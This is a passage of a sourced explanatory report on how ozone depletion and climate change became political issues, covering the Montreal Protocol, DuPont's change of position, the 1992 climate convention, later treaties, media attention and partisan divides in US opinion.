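Support for the treaty then came from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, whose economists were not known for favoring environmental regulation. *Ozone Background Paper* (Moore, 1987), a one-page memo dated May 15, set out their estimate. The Council used the EPA's risk assessment to calculate that the freeze and the 20 percent cut would prevent about 992,900 American deaths from skin cancer among people then alive and those born up to 2075. It valued these lives at $1,328 billion in 1987 dollars, after discounting future deaths, and put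 the cost at no more than $13 billion, making the benefits about 100 times the cost. It estimated that the further 30 percent cut would save another 78,700 lives, worth $106 billion. Moore gave no separate cost for this cut, but wrote that it appeared to be justified, with a much smaller ratio of benefits to costs.

The estimate depended on models of ozone loss far into the future and on the assumption that people would not change their behaviour, for instance by avoiding the sun. But even if the EPA had overstated the deaths tenfold, the benefits would still have been about ten times the cost. Moore also left out cataracts, non-fatal cancers and all damage to anything other than human health.

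DeCanio (2003), in *Economic Analysis, Environmental Policy, and Intergenerational Justice in the Reagan Administration*, concluded that economic arguments played a significant role in the American decision to lead. The State Department had written down its principles for a treaty in November 1986, six months before Moore's memo, so the economists cannot have originated the American position, but they helped to save it.

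On June 18, 1987, Reagan met his advisers and wrote in his diary that he did not have the answers. The Council of Economic Advisers conceded in its talking points for that meeting, *Stratospheric Ozone* (1987), that it had been sceptical at first because environmentalists had too often raised false alarms. It then argued that if the international talks failed, Congress or the courts might impose controls on the United States alone, giving foreign producers a free ride.

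Six days later, Reagan initialled every option that the State Department and the EPA supported. Nobody has found a record of his reasons. Benedick credited Secretary of State George Shultz, who had pressed for a decision by the president, but Benedick worked for Shultz's department. The National Security Archive thinks the cost estimate must have mattered too, and adds that the Iran-Contra scandal had weakened the administration's conservatives by then. Reagan had skin cancers removed in 1985 and 1987, and some scholars have speculated that this also influenced him.

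The threat of American-only rules was credible. Without a treaty, NRDC's lawsuit over the EPA's failure to regulate was likely to end in a court order. Senator John Chafee, a Republican, had introduced bills to control CFCs. He asked Benedick at a hearing in May 1987 whether the bills had helped in the negotiations, and Benedick said yes.

### DuPont changes its position

No company had more at stake than DuPont, which in the mid-1970s had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's. Its CFC business did poorly after the spray-can ban. According to Maxwell and Briscoe, American producers lost about 20 percent of the world market because of the ban. They had too many factories, and the real price of CFCs stayed flat for more than a decade. European companies, meanwhile, went on selling CFCs for spray cans. DuPont therefore knew from experience that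 when one country regulated alone, its producers could lose business while foreign companies kept selling.

By the late 1970s, DuPont's scientists had already identified several substitutes for CFCs, but all were too toxic or too expensive. The company stopped funding the research when regulation stalled in the early 1980s. Richard Heckert, who later became its chairman, explained that customers would never choose a more expensive chemical while CFCs were still on sale.

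By the mid-1980s, growing use of CFCs in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foams had more than offset the fall in their use in spray cans. In June 1986 McFarland and Joe Steed, the environmental manager of DuPont's CFC division, began to calculate how continued growth would affect the ozone layer. They found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. Steed also believed that strict American regulation was coming unless the industry acted first. Senior managers accepted that production should not rise above its existing level, and DuPont announced its new policy in September, after waiting for its trade association to make its announcement.

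DuPont was offering a ceiling on production, well short of the cuts the EPA wanted. Still, Maxwell and Briscoe call this the critical moment in the controversy. Refrigerator manufacturers would not design new products around a chemical whose supply could not grow, so a ceiling encouraged a switch to substitutes. The industry also conceded that it could develop these within about five years, which undermined its old argument that nothing could replace CFCs. European producers suspected that DuPont had made a secret technical breakthrough, and they would accept only a limit that left room for growth.

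Maxwell and Briscoe argue that DuPont expected to profit from substitutes for CFCs. It could sell them at an estimated five to ten times the price of CFCs, in a market that only a few large chemical companies had the skill and money to enter. Customers would accept the higher price because the gas made up only a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. In 1987 an international team of experts assembled by the EPA estimated that substitutes would cost three to five times as much to produce as CFCs. Substitutes would therefore sell only if governments restricted the cheaper CFCs.

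Some writers link DuPont's change of position to an expiring patent, but company officials told Maxwell and Briscoe that the patent had played no part. DuPont said it had followed the science. Within days of the Ozone Trends Panel's report in March 1988, the company announced that it would phase out CFCs entirely, and one of its executives later told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effects that week. This may well be true, since managers had accepted in 1986 that the company's future lay in substitutes and so had less to discuss. One manager also argued that rivals would announce a withdrawal if DuPont didn't, and wanted DuPont to get the credit. An executive at ICI, DuPont's British competitor, said that the end of CFCs had been clear for some time.

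DuPont gained less than it had hoped. It had planned to meet up to 40 percent of future demand with hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which harm ozone less than CFCs, but in 1990 Congress restricted those too. Congress also taxed the extra profits that producers could make as CFCs became scarce. Electronics firms, which had bought the most profitable of DuPont's remaining CFCs to clean circuit boards, switched to water-based cleaning or processes that needed no cleaning. According to Andersen and colleagues, only about 15 percent of the uses of ozone-depleting substances eventually moved to fluorinated replacements of the kind DuPont sold.

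The profit motive helps to explain why DuPont preferred a treaty to American rules, but it does not explain why the company moved in 1986 and not in 1980. The basic chemistry of the substitutes had hardly changed in between, but the ozone hole, the lawsuit and the EPA's new leadership had all made regulation more likely.

### Was the public alarmed?

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, rejects the idea that voters forced governments to act on ozone. He made his case in *Technology was the key factor in saving the ozone layer*, which Dialogue Earth published for the treaty's twenty-fifth anniversary. He cites a poll of Americans from December 1987 and January 1988 in which ozone depletion ranked fourteenth of 28 environmental problems. Fewer than half expressed "serious concern" about it, and more worried about farm runoff and contaminated tap water. Pielke adds that newspapers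 paid little attention to ozone between 1977 and 1985. The *New York Times* ran about 20 stories in 1982, but ten leading newspapers together published fewer than that in every other year of that period.

Other accounts say the public was alarmed. Benedick said that information from scientists and the media "mobilized public opinion" and so helped create political agreement. Maxwell and Briscoe write that the hole aroused strong fears among the public. Neither cites a survey. Benedick describes only one example of public action in detail, the collapse of spray-can sales between 1976 and 1978, long before the hole was reported.

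Pielke has the better evidence, but it is thin. The newspaper count ends in the year of the discovery, so it cannot show whether coverage rose afterwards. The poll took place about three months after the signing, when some people may have thought that governments had dealt with the problem, and before the Ozone Trends Panel reported losses over the northern hemisphere. There is no comparable poll from before the hole was discovered. The poll result still makes it unlikely that overwhelming public demand produced the Montreal Protocol, but the poll was too early to measure opinion from 1988 to 1990, when governments decided to end production.

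Officials can also worry about an issue that does not rank high in polls. Environmental groups were well organised. In 1986, 79 of them in Europe and America called for a complete phase-out within ten years, and schoolchildren confronted McDonald's over its foam packaging. When Hodel's group tried to weaken the American position, the State Department warned of a "domestic political backlash". Its officials evidently thought enough people cared for a retreat to be politically damaging.

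Pielke's own explanation is technology. He points out that DuPont identified the leading substitute, the gas HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. But the substitute then sat unused for years while CFC production grew, which is a problem for his explanation. He partly acknowledges this when he quotes the political scientist Karen Litfin, who compared substitutes and regulation to the chicken and the egg.

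### How the treaty worked

The Montreal Protocol required industrial countries to cut CFCs to half of their 1986 level by the end of the century. It also put a freeze on halons, a related group of gases used in fire extinguishers. According to Works in Progress, these limits were too weak to stop the ozone hole from growing. But the modest start made it easier for reluctant governments to sign, and the negotiators had designed the treaty so that they could tighten it later.

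The Montreal Protocol scheduled regular reviews so that governments could speed up the timetable for cutting ozone-depleting chemicals, or add new ones to the list, as the evidence changed. In 1988 Tolba set up four panels to assess the science, the environmental effects, the available technology and the economics. He insisted on qualified experts and allowed no political censorship of their findings. For the technology panel he sought out engineers from companies and armed forces that had already promised to stop using the chemicals, so some of the people judging the substitutes were also trying to use them. Benedick described the treaty as a process for narrowing uncertainty, which allowed countries to act before they agreed on how bad the problem was.

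The treaty also restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. Otherwise a government could have refused to join, attracted CFC factories and sold their output to everyone else. Almost all the major producers had signed, so an outsider risked losing its best markets. Even in developing countries, multinational companies owned many of the factories that used CFCs, and much of what those factories produced went to countries inside the treaty.

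American negotiators had proposed to define a country's CFC consumption as its production plus imports, minus exports and any CFCs it destroyed, so a country could not meet its target just by closing its own factories and buying CFCs abroad. The Americans also supported a grace period for developing countries, whose use could rise for some years before the limits applied.

This concession was not enough for many developing countries. They pointed out that industrial countries had caused the problem and consumed more than 80 percent of the world's CFCs. But consumption in developing countries was growing quickly, and the treaty would fail if the largest of them stayed out. At the London meeting in June 1990, the industrial countries agreed to create the Multilateral Fund, which pays the extra cost of switching to substitutes for countries that use less than 0.3 kilograms of ozone-depleting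 substances per person a year. They also promised to help with access to the new technology but, to DuPont's benefit, refused to force companies to license it. After settling the funding, governments agreed to end CFC production by 2000.

Governments kept strengthening the treaty for decades. The list of controlled substances grew from 8 to more than 90, and in 2009 the Protocol became the first treaty that every UN member had ratified. World consumption of ozone-depleting substances was 25 percent below its 1986 level within a year of the treaty taking effect, and nearly 80 percent below it within a decade. By 2021 it had fallen by 99.7 percent.

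### The state of the ozone layer

Recovery is much slower than the fall in consumption because CFCs stay in the air for so long. The size of the hole also varies with the weather. In its September bulletin, WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. When the loss was greatest, the Antarctic was missing 36.7 million tons of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million tons between 1990 and 2010. NOAA reported in November 2026 that the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 25 million square kilometres at the height of the season. An unusually strong ring of winds around Antarctica caused the larger hole. NOAA's scientists estimate that the same weather would have produced a hole 1 to 2 million square miles (about 2.6 to 5.2 million square kilometres) larger if the air held as much ozone-depleting gas as it did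 in 2000. They still expect the ozone layer to recover later this century.

Based on the last full international assessment, from 2022, WMO expects ozone to return to its 1980 level around 2066 over Antarctica, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere. The next full report is due for release at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

One significant gap in the treaty is its exemption for chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Governments allowed it because they assumed that only about 0.5 percent would escape and that production would decline. According to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026), a study published in *Nature Communications* in April found that this use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024 and that about 3.6 percent escapes. The researchers calculated that, at current rates, the leaks could delay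 recovery over the middle latitudes by about seven years, to 2073. Without the delay, recovery would come in about 2066, much later than WMO's date of 2040 for most of the world. The two forecasts probably measure recovery in different ways, so the estimated delay is more informative than the date.

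## Climate change becomes a political issue, 1965 to 1992

A treaty limited CFCs 13 years after the first warning about them. The first treaty on climate change came 27 years after an official warning to an American president, and it did not require any country to cut its emissions.

### Early warnings, 1965 to 1979

Burning coal, oil and gas releases carbon dioxide. The gas lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the ground gives off and sends part of it back down. More carbon dioxide therefore makes the lower air warmer. Scientists suggested around 1900 that this could change the climate, but for decades they had no good measurements. Between 1958 and 1963, instruments in Hawaii and at the South Pole recorded a 1.36 percent rise in carbon dioxide, equal to about half of what people had released by burning fuel in those years.

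A group under the oceanographer Roger Revelle reported these measurements to President Lyndon Johnson in an appendix to the President's Science Advisory Committee's *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment* (1965). The group expected about 25 percent more carbon dioxide in the air by 2000 than in the nineteenth century, and estimated the resulting warming at 0.6 to 4°C. The range was wide mainly because of water vapour, which also traps heat. The low figure assumed that the amount of vapour in the air would stay the same, and the high figure assumed that it would rise with the temperature. Revelle's group thought that the calculation probably overstated the warming, and that nobody could yet make a useful prediction. The world had also cooled slightly between 1940 and 1960, even though more than 40 percent of the increase in carbon dioxide from fossil fuels took place in those years.

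Physics Today's *Climate science 50 years later* calls the appendix the first official warning on the subject from scientists to policymakers. Revelle's group recommended decades of further measurement and research into ways of cooling the planet, such as scattering reflective particles over the oceans for about $500 million a year, but did not recommend burning less fuel. Earlier in 1965, Johnson had told Congress that fossil fuels were steadily adding carbon dioxide to the air, in a message quoted by the history blog All Our Yesterdays. But his letter introducing the report did not mention the gas. The appendix took up 23 pages of a long report on sewage, pesticides, smog and other pollution.

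Droughts in the early 1970s made more people wonder about the climate. According to Weart's *The Public and Climate* (2018), experts confused the issue by debating whether pollution would bring warming or a new ice age. Most had settled on warming by 1979, when the White House science office asked the National Academy of Sciences for an independent check. Nine scientists led by Jule Charney, a meteorologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, met for five days that July. They asked how well anyone could predict the climate if the future amount of carbon dioxide were known, and did not try to forecast fuel use. Monash Lens' *Forty years ago, scientists predicted climate change* quotes their estimate that doubling carbon dioxide would most probably warm the world by about 3°C, with a probable error of 1.5°C.

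The foreword to the National Research Council's *Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (1979) warned that, because the oceans would slow the visible warming, "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late". Rowland and Molina's warning about CFCs had also involved delayed effects, but it had led to proposals for a ban within months. Governments responded to the early climate studies mostly by spending more on research, and few adopted policies to reduce emissions, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Creating the IPCC*.

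### What the public knew

The greenhouse effect first reached the front page of the *New York Times* in 1981, in a story based on a paper by James Hansen, a NASA climate scientist. In 1983 the EPA warned that people would feel the effects of warming within a few years. Days later, the National Academy of Sciences published a much calmer report, which Reagan's officials used to call the EPA alarmist, and national television covered the dispute. But coverage was falling by 1984, according to the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change Since 1980* (2025). Journalists and activists were occupied with acid rain and nuclear war. Nobody had yet asked the public to pay for a solution, so this early decline fits Hilgartner and Bosk's account of problems competing for attention better than it fits Downs's cycle.

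Polls from the period show that the coverage had achieved little. In the table below, the figures for 1981 and September 1988 come from the American Institute of Physics, and the others come from Kasperson in *Climate Change, The Media, and Public Awareness*.

| US poll | Had heard or read of the greenhouse effect | How serious people thought it was |
|---|---|---|
| 1981 | 38% | Nearly two-thirds said "somewhat" or "very" serious |
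| 1982 | Less than half | 12% said very serious |
| 1986 | About 40% | 24% said very serious |
| December 1987 to January 1988 | No figure | 33% said very serious; 24th of 28 environmental hazards |
| September 1988 | 58% | No figure |

Public awareness of climate change stayed almost the same between 1981 and 1986. Many people called the problem serious once an interviewer had described it, but it did not appear on the list when pollsters asked Americans in 1983, 1984 and 1985 to name their own environmental concerns. Even people who had heard of it often misunderstood it. Canadians were split about equally among those who blamed industrial pollution, nuclear tests and space exploration.

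### Villach and the plan for a climate panel

In October 1985, when most Americans still knew nothing about climate change, UNEP, WMO and the International Council of Scientific Unions brought together climate scientists from several countries in Villach, Austria. Earlier discussions had concentrated on carbon dioxide, but the Villach scientists also counted methane, CFCs and other gases. They concluded that, before the middle of the twenty-first century, the combined effect of all these gases could equal that of doubled carbon dioxide. Jill Jäger, who attended, recalled that a danger people had thought was a hundred years away was suddenly "coming within the next generation". According to the International Science Council, the meeting was also the first to call for scientists and policymakers to work together on possible responses.

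Franz (1997), in *The Development of an International Agenda for Climate Change*, argues that the science had not changed significantly by the time of the Villach meeting, but that the participants drew new political conclusions from it. Many other accounts credit a new scientific consensus at Villach with putting climate change on the political agenda. The participants were an international group, and they met seven months after governments had agreed on the Vienna Convention, when action on a global environmental problem looked more feasible. The warming estimates partly support Franz's argument, since an advisory group set up after Villach expected warming of 1.5 to 4.5°C, the same range as Charney's. However, the warming was now expected sooner, which was important because it moved the danger into the lifetimes of people already born.

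Tolba, still the head of UNEP, wanted a climate convention to follow the ozone agreements. The Environmental Defense Fund reports that he wrote to Secretary of State George Shultz after Villach to ask for international action. After long discussion, American officials decided they could support a government-run scientific panel as a first step. This became the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses published research and reports to governments.

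Officials had more than one reason to want such a panel. Allan (2014), in a review of the scholarship, cites the view that governments created it to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. The Villach scientists had begun to recommend policies, and governments would have more say over a body whose members they appointed. The International Science Council instead says that scientists wanted to keep their research independent of politics. A panel also let reluctant governments respond to the warnings without limiting emissions. But it committed governments to regular reports that they would later find hard to dismiss, because their own delegates had approved the summaries.

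### The summer of 1988

Hansen told Congress in November 1987 that warming would soon become apparent. Newspapers were full of news about a severe winter storm, and few reporters took notice. He suggested to Senator Timothy Wirth's staff that a hearing in hot weather might have worked better, and they scheduled the next one for the summer. When it took place on June 23, 1988, drought was damaging crops across the United States and the temperature in Washington reached a record high.

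In his testimony, Hansen (1988), in *Greenhouse Effect and Global Climate Change*, made three claims:

1. The world was warmer in 1988 than at any time in about 100 years of measurements.
2. The greenhouse effect was the cause. Temperatures were about 0.4°C above the average for 1950 to 1980, and the probability of so large a rise by chance was about 1 percent. He was therefore 99 percent confident that the warming trend was real. He attributed the trend to greenhouse gases with "a high degree of confidence", but gave no percentage.
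3. The warming was already large enough to make hot summers more common. In Washington, one summer in three had been hot by his definition between 1950 and 1980. His computer model put the chance at 55 to 70 percent in the 1990s.

Hansen added that nobody could blame a particular drought on the greenhouse effect. News reports left out some of these distinctions. The Daily Herald (1988) reported only a 1 percent chance that Hansen was wrong to blame man-made gases, a stronger claim than he had made. The mistake was understandable, since he had also said that scientists had detected the greenhouse effect and that "it is changing our climate now". Several respected scientists publicly criticised him for going beyond the evidence.

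The following week, scientists and officials met in Toronto for a conference on the changing atmosphere. They called for the world to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 percent by 2005, but they had no power to bind their governments. More reporters came than expected. The drought continued and Yellowstone National Park burned. American newspapers published ten times as many articles on global warming in 1988 as in 1987, and members of Congress introduced about 32 climate bills. Presidential candidate George H. W. Bush promised to rally other countries against global warming, according to Columbia Magazine.

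The summer probably had less effect on public awareness than on news coverage. In September, 58 percent of Americans had heard of the greenhouse effect, but the American Institute of Physics estimates that roughly half the public already knew of the problem when the summer began. If so, the drought and the hearing added only about eight percentage points. Accounts of the year often compare the September figure with the 38 percent of 1981, which also counts any increase before the summer.

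On September 27, Margaret Thatcher, the British prime minister, raised the subject in a speech to the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science. She said that humanity might have "unwittingly begun a massive experiment with the system of this planet itself". Revelle's group had used almost the same image in 1965. Thatcher was an unusual messenger because she was both a trained chemist and a leading conservative, at a time when American conservatives tended to dismiss environmental warnings as left-wing propaganda. Her support made the issue harder to dismiss as a cause of the left. Few people heard the speech, and she recalled in her memoirs that television stations had not bothered to send crews. She had more influence through her office. Speaking at the United Nations in November 1989, she called for a climate convention, and in 1990 she offered to return British emissions to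 their 1990 level by 2005, provided that other countries did their share.

The order of events shows how much of 1988 people had prepared before the drought.

| Event in 1988 | Preparation before the drought |
|---|---|
| Hansen's testimony, June | He had testified in 1986 and 1987. Wirth's staff chose summer on purpose but could not have planned on a drought. |
| Toronto conference, June | It built on earlier meetings, including workshops on policy in 1987, and opened only four days after Hansen's testimony. |
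| Thatcher's speech, September | No clear evidence of earlier planning. |
| First session of the IPCC, November | Proposals were circulating by 1987, after Tolba's approach to the American government. |

### Did the weather make the issue?

The sociologist Sheldon Ungar argued in *The Rise and (Relative) Decline of Global Warming as a Social Problem* (1992) that the 1988 drought was decisive. He built on Hilgartner and Bosk's idea that problems compete for attention, and added that the audience's mood matters. Scientists had been making claims about warming for years with little response, but the drought created what he called a social scare, and people who were frightened by the weather became willing to listen. In his view, environmental claims succeed when they "piggyback on dramatic real-world events", and people lose interest in the claims as they stop worrying about the event.

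Hansen's two hearings are close to a test of this point. He gave Congress similar warnings in November and June, but only the June warning made headlines. The comparison is imperfect because he went further in June by saying that the greenhouse effect had already arrived. Still, a somewhat bolder statement would probably not have drawn such a response during a winter storm. Wirth and his staff understood Ungar's point four years before he published it.

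The drought does not fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event very well, because it developed over months and scientists could not say that greenhouse gases had caused it. But it was useful to people who were already warning about climate change, as Birkland's theory would predict. Kasperson expected the media to continue taking up climate change in years of extreme weather and dropping it in ordinary ones.

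The second half of Ungar's argument needs more qualification. Coverage did fall from its peak when normal weather returned, and the winter of 1989 was cold. But coverage then fluctuated around a much higher level than in the early 1980s, and the annual number of newspaper articles kept rising for several years. Cambridge Reports, a polling firm, found that the share of Americans who saw the greenhouse effect as a large threat rose more between 1987 and 1989 than the share for any other environmental problem, though hazardous waste, pollution and pesticides still worried Americans more. This looks more like Downs's higher plateau than a return to obscurity, although worry about all kinds of environmental problems was growing in those years.

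Ungar's theory also explains the public agenda better than the political one, because officials and scientists could keep working on climate change without a new scare every summer. Plans for the IPCC were under way before the 1988 drought, and the panel continued its work after public attention to the drought had faded. It published its first assessment in 1990. That year the UN General Assembly set up a committee to negotiate a climate convention, and talks began in 1991.

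The drought may still have led more senior politicians to take up the issue. Environment ministers met on climate change in the Dutch town of Noordwijk in 1989, and the leaders of the seven largest industrial democracies gave environmental issues prominence at their Paris summit that year. Franz points out that the successful ozone treaty also encouraged this attention, so neither the treaty nor the drought can be credited alone. The evidence suggests at least that a panel would probably have existed without the drought, but that presidents and prime ministers might have paid it less attention.

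### The 1992 convention

Governments signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change at the Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992. Its objective was to stabilise greenhouse gases in the air at a level that would prevent dangerous human interference with the climate. The convention required every member to count its emissions, prepare a national programme on climate change and report on it. Industrial countries had to adopt policies to limit their emissions, and the richest had to help pay for developing countries' efforts. Members would meet regularly and review whether their commitments were adequate.

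The negotiators did not define "dangerous" or set a binding limit on any country's emissions. Industrial countries accepted only the aim of returning to their 1990 levels by the end of the decade, in wording so vague that a government could miss the target without clearly breaking the treaty. Developing countries accepted no target. The convention did, however, legally require countries to report on their emissions.

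The wording was weak mainly because of American opposition. Most western European governments wanted a firm commitment to hold emissions at 1990 levels. The Bush administration argued that binding targets would cost too much while the science remained uncertain, and Bush was not willing to go to Rio to sign them. The United States produced more carbon dioxide than any other country, and European governments preferred a weak treaty with it to a strong one without it. Oil exporters also opposed limits on fossil fuels, and developing countries refused to restrict their growth to solve a problem that richer countries had mostly caused.

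Cautious governments could find some support in the science. Hansen thought scientists had already detected the greenhouse effect, but the IPCC judged in its 1990 assessment that unequivocal detection was unlikely for a decade or more. But it also predicted substantial warming, so governments could cite the same report to justify either acting at once or waiting.

Supporters of firmer action could also hope that a weak convention would lead to a strong treaty, as the Vienna Convention had. But only a few companies made CFCs, whereas almost every business and household depended on fossil fuels, which had no cheap replacement in 1992.

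Climate change moved onto the political agenda quickly. In 1986 most Americans had not heard of it, and six years later more than 150 governments signed a treaty about it. This attention had much less effect on emissions. Many bills followed the summer of 1988, but none that would have capped carbon dioxide became law, and the Global Change Research Act of 1990 mainly organised more research. In 2005, the deadline for the 20 percent cut proposed in Toronto, the world released about a third more carbon dioxide from fossil fuels than in 1988. The US Senate approved the treaty in October 1992 with little opposition, but industry groups and many Republicans fought much harder once governments began to negotiate binding cuts.

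## Climate change since 1992

The 1992 convention left binding limits on emissions for later. Governments tried to set them in the Kyoto Protocol of December 1997, which gave each industrial country a limit for 2008 to 2012 but gave developing countries none. Together, the limits would have cut industrial countries' combined emissions to about 5 percent below their 1990 level.

The Kyoto Protocol required the United States to cut its emissions by 7 percent, but five months before it was adopted, the US Senate had voted 95 to 0 not to ratify any treaty that bound the United States without also binding developing countries, or that would seriously harm the economy. President Clinton signed the Protocol in 1998 but never submitted it to the Senate, and President George W. Bush abandoned it in 2001. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) reports that in 1998 polls, a strong majority of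 Americans wanted the Senate to ratify it. The Protocol took effect in 2005 without the United States.

The Paris Agreement of December 2015 avoided the problem by letting each country choose its own target. Members must report their emissions and submit a new target every five years, but the treaty does not oblige them to meet it. This allowed President Obama to join without a vote in the Senate, and later presidents to leave just as easily.

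### Waves of attention

The Media and Climate Change Observatory (MeCCO) at the University of Colorado has counted news stories worldwide on climate change since 2004. Gallup has asked Americans since 1989 how much they worry about global warming. The table combines these series with other evidence for the years before 2004.

| Wave | What came before it | News coverage | Americans who worried "a great deal" |
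|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | The Kyoto talks and a White House publicity campaign | Rose sharply | 40% in 2000, down to 26% in 2004 |
| 2006 to 2009 | Al Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, a new IPCC report, climate bills in Congress, the Copenhagen summit | 2007 and 2009 were the highest years until 2019 | 41% in 2007, down to 25% in 2011 |
| 2018 to 2021 | An IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming, school strikes, Joe Biden's election, the Glasgow summit | 2021 was the highest year on record | 46% in 2020, down to 39% in 2023 |
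| 2025 to 2026 | No new wave | 2025 was 38% below 2021, and coverage fell further in 2026 | 40% in 2025, 44% in 2026 |

The figures on worry about climate change come from Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S.* (2026), The Journalist's Resource, and Hertsgaard's *Americans Are Concerned About Climate Change—but They Should Be Afraid* (2025).

Whether the low points rose depends on the measure. American coverage fell a long way after the second wave. *Robert Brulle* (2013), a blog post on the sociologist's work, quotes him as saying in October 2012 that coverage was back to about its 2002 level. Worry was slightly lower in 2011 than in 2004. The first two waves therefore show no sign of the higher plateau that Downs expected.

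Since the third wave, coverage and public worry have so far stayed above their earlier lows. MeCCO's *A Review of Media Coverage of Climate Change and Global Warming* (2025) ranks 2025 tenth of 22 years for coverage, above every year from 2010 to 2018. The low point for worry was 14 percentage points higher in 2023 than in 2011. However, coverage may still be falling. According to MeCCO's *Windfall war profits* (2026), it was 25 percent lower in the first eight months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. If the whole year ends that far down, coverage will be less than half of what it was in 2021. The decline had slowed by August, when coverage was only 2 percent lower than a year earlier.

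Other American counts also show a steep fall in coverage. Truthdig's *Climate Coverage Plunges, Though Crisis More Dire Than Ever* (2026) reports that the share of online news stories containing the phrase "climate change" fell from 2.4 percent in 2021 to 1.3 percent in 2025. Coverage on the main broadcast television networks dropped by 35 percent in 2025.

Yet Americans were about as worried in 2026 as they had been at the peak in 2020. News coverage and public concern rose and fell together between 2006 and 2010, but not after 2021. This is a problem for Downs's view that the media move on because the public gets bored. Competition for news space explains the recent fall in coverage better. Grist dates the start of the shift to the COVID-19 pandemic. Chris Mooney's *The worrying question about climate journalism right now* quotes MeCCO's lead researcher, Max Boykoff, who finds it "quite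 probable" that other events are taking up limited news space. These may include the wars in Ukraine and Gaza and the second Trump administration's rapid succession of announcements. Mooney also suspects fatigue at the lack of progress, which is closer to Downs's explanation.

Worry also differs by party. Between 2009 and 2016, an average of 49 percent of Democrats and 15 percent of Republicans worried a great deal. Since 2017, the averages have been 69 and 11 percent, and in 2026 the Republican figure fell to 6 percent, the lowest Gallup has recorded. The higher national average since 2017 is due entirely to Democrats and independents.

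### How the parties divided

Climate change did not start as a partisan issue in the United States. Reagan's administration helped create the IPCC, and George H. W. Bush signed the 1992 convention. As late as 2001, 52 percent of Republicans and 72 percent of Democrats told Gallup that human activity was the main cause of warming. By 2026 the figures were 28 and 90 percent.

Companies that produced or used a lot of fossil fuel began to organise early. In 1989 they founded the Global Climate Coalition, which spent tens of millions of dollars on advertising and political contributions before it closed in 2001. Conservative think tanks took up the subject too. McCright and Dunlap (2000), in *Challenging Global Warming as a Social Problem*, analysed what these groups published between 1990 and 1997 and found three main arguments:

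1. The evidence for global warming is weak or wrong.
2. Warming would bring substantial benefits if it happened.
3. Policies to prevent it would do more harm than good.

The third argument did not depend on the other two. It concerned the cost of a solution, which Downs had identified as the weakness of most public problems. In their later study, McCright and Dunlap argue that the think tanks gained influence after Republicans won control of Congress in 1994. Scientists who doubted the mainstream view, many with ties to the fossil fuel industry, then appeared more often at hearings and in major newspapers.

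The timing makes it hard to tell whether think tanks led Republican politicians or followed them. AI Impacts' *A Narrative History of Environmentalism's Partisanship* notes that a major conservative think tank first published a sceptical work in 1991, but such works became common only in 1996 and 1997. By then Republicans had campaigned against Clinton's failed energy tax of 1993. AI Impacts puts more weight on individual decisions, including environmental groups' choice to ally with Gore and other Democrats without looking for an equally prominent Republican. It notes that environmentalism did not become partisan in France or South Korea, although both countries have bitter party politics.

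The publicity around the Kyoto debate then divided the public. Surveys before and after the debate showed that more Americans had become aware of climate change, but that overall support for action had not changed. Strong Democrats had moved towards the administration's position and strong Republicans had moved away from it.

Republican strategists later explicitly advised candidates to cast doubt on the science. In a 2002 memo, the pollster Frank Luntz told them to stress scientific uncertainty and suggested the line "We must not rush to judgment before all the facts are in." Guber and Bosso (2012), in *Issue Framing, Agenda-Setting, and Environmental Discourse*, have little doubt that this helped Republicans in that year's elections, though the environment was only one of many issues.

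Most voters did not read think-tank reports or strategy memos. Political scientists think voters learned the party positions from elite cues, which are signals from politicians and other prominent people about what to think of an issue, often depending on one's party. Guber (2013), in *A Cooling Climate for Change?*, compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010 and found that people divided by party only as they learned about the issue and became familiar with these cues. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, similarly found that conservatives who followed the news were more likely to doubt global warming. Following the news made no difference to their views on evolution, which politicians rarely discuss.

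Republicans may have become sceptical of climate change largely in reaction to prominent Democrats who called for action. Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue this in *Party Cues in the News*, using nearly 200 polls and an automated analysis of news stories, and their experiment on 3,000 Americans supported the explanation. In The Breakthrough Institute's *Debate*, they add that there is little evidence that the industry's campaign reached the public directly. George Marshall, the founder of the charity Climate Outreach, replies there that oil companies and think tanks supplied the arguments that others repeated.

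These accounts can be reconciled, because a campaign could block a treaty by influencing a few dozen senators and giving them arguments, without persuading many voters. Egan and Mullin (2023), in *US Partisan Polarization on Climate Change*, also point to material interests. Republican voters are more likely to live in places and work in industries that depend on fossil fuels, so their representatives had reasons to oppose limits regardless of what think tanks published.

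### What moved American concern from 2002 to 2010

In *Shifting public opinion on climate change* (2012), the sociologists Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins compared possible influences on public concern. They combined 74 surveys of more than 84,000 people into a quarterly index covering January 2002 to December 2010. The index corresponds roughly to the percentage of Americans who saw climate change as a serious threat.

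It stayed between about 41 and 45 until 2005, climbed to about 53 in the third quarter of 2007, and was below 45 again by the end of 2008. It rose briefly in 2009, when the House of Representatives debated a major climate bill, and then returned to where it had started. The researchers tested how well several factors explained these changes. The table draws on their university's press release, *Political leaders play key role in how worried Americans are* (2012), and on Brulle and Jenkins's summary of the results, *Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (2012).

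| Factor | How they measured it | Effect on concern |
|---|---|---|
| Politicians' signals | Statements, recorded votes and hearings in Congress | The largest. Statements by Democrats raised concern, and Republican votes against environmental bills lowered it. |
| The economy | Economic output and unemployment | The second largest. Concern fell in the recession. |
| News coverage | Number of stories | Significant, but coverage itself mostly followed politicians and the economy. |
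| Advocacy | Articles in environmental and conservative magazines; mentions of Gore's film in the *New York Times* | Small, except for a strong but brief boost from the film. |
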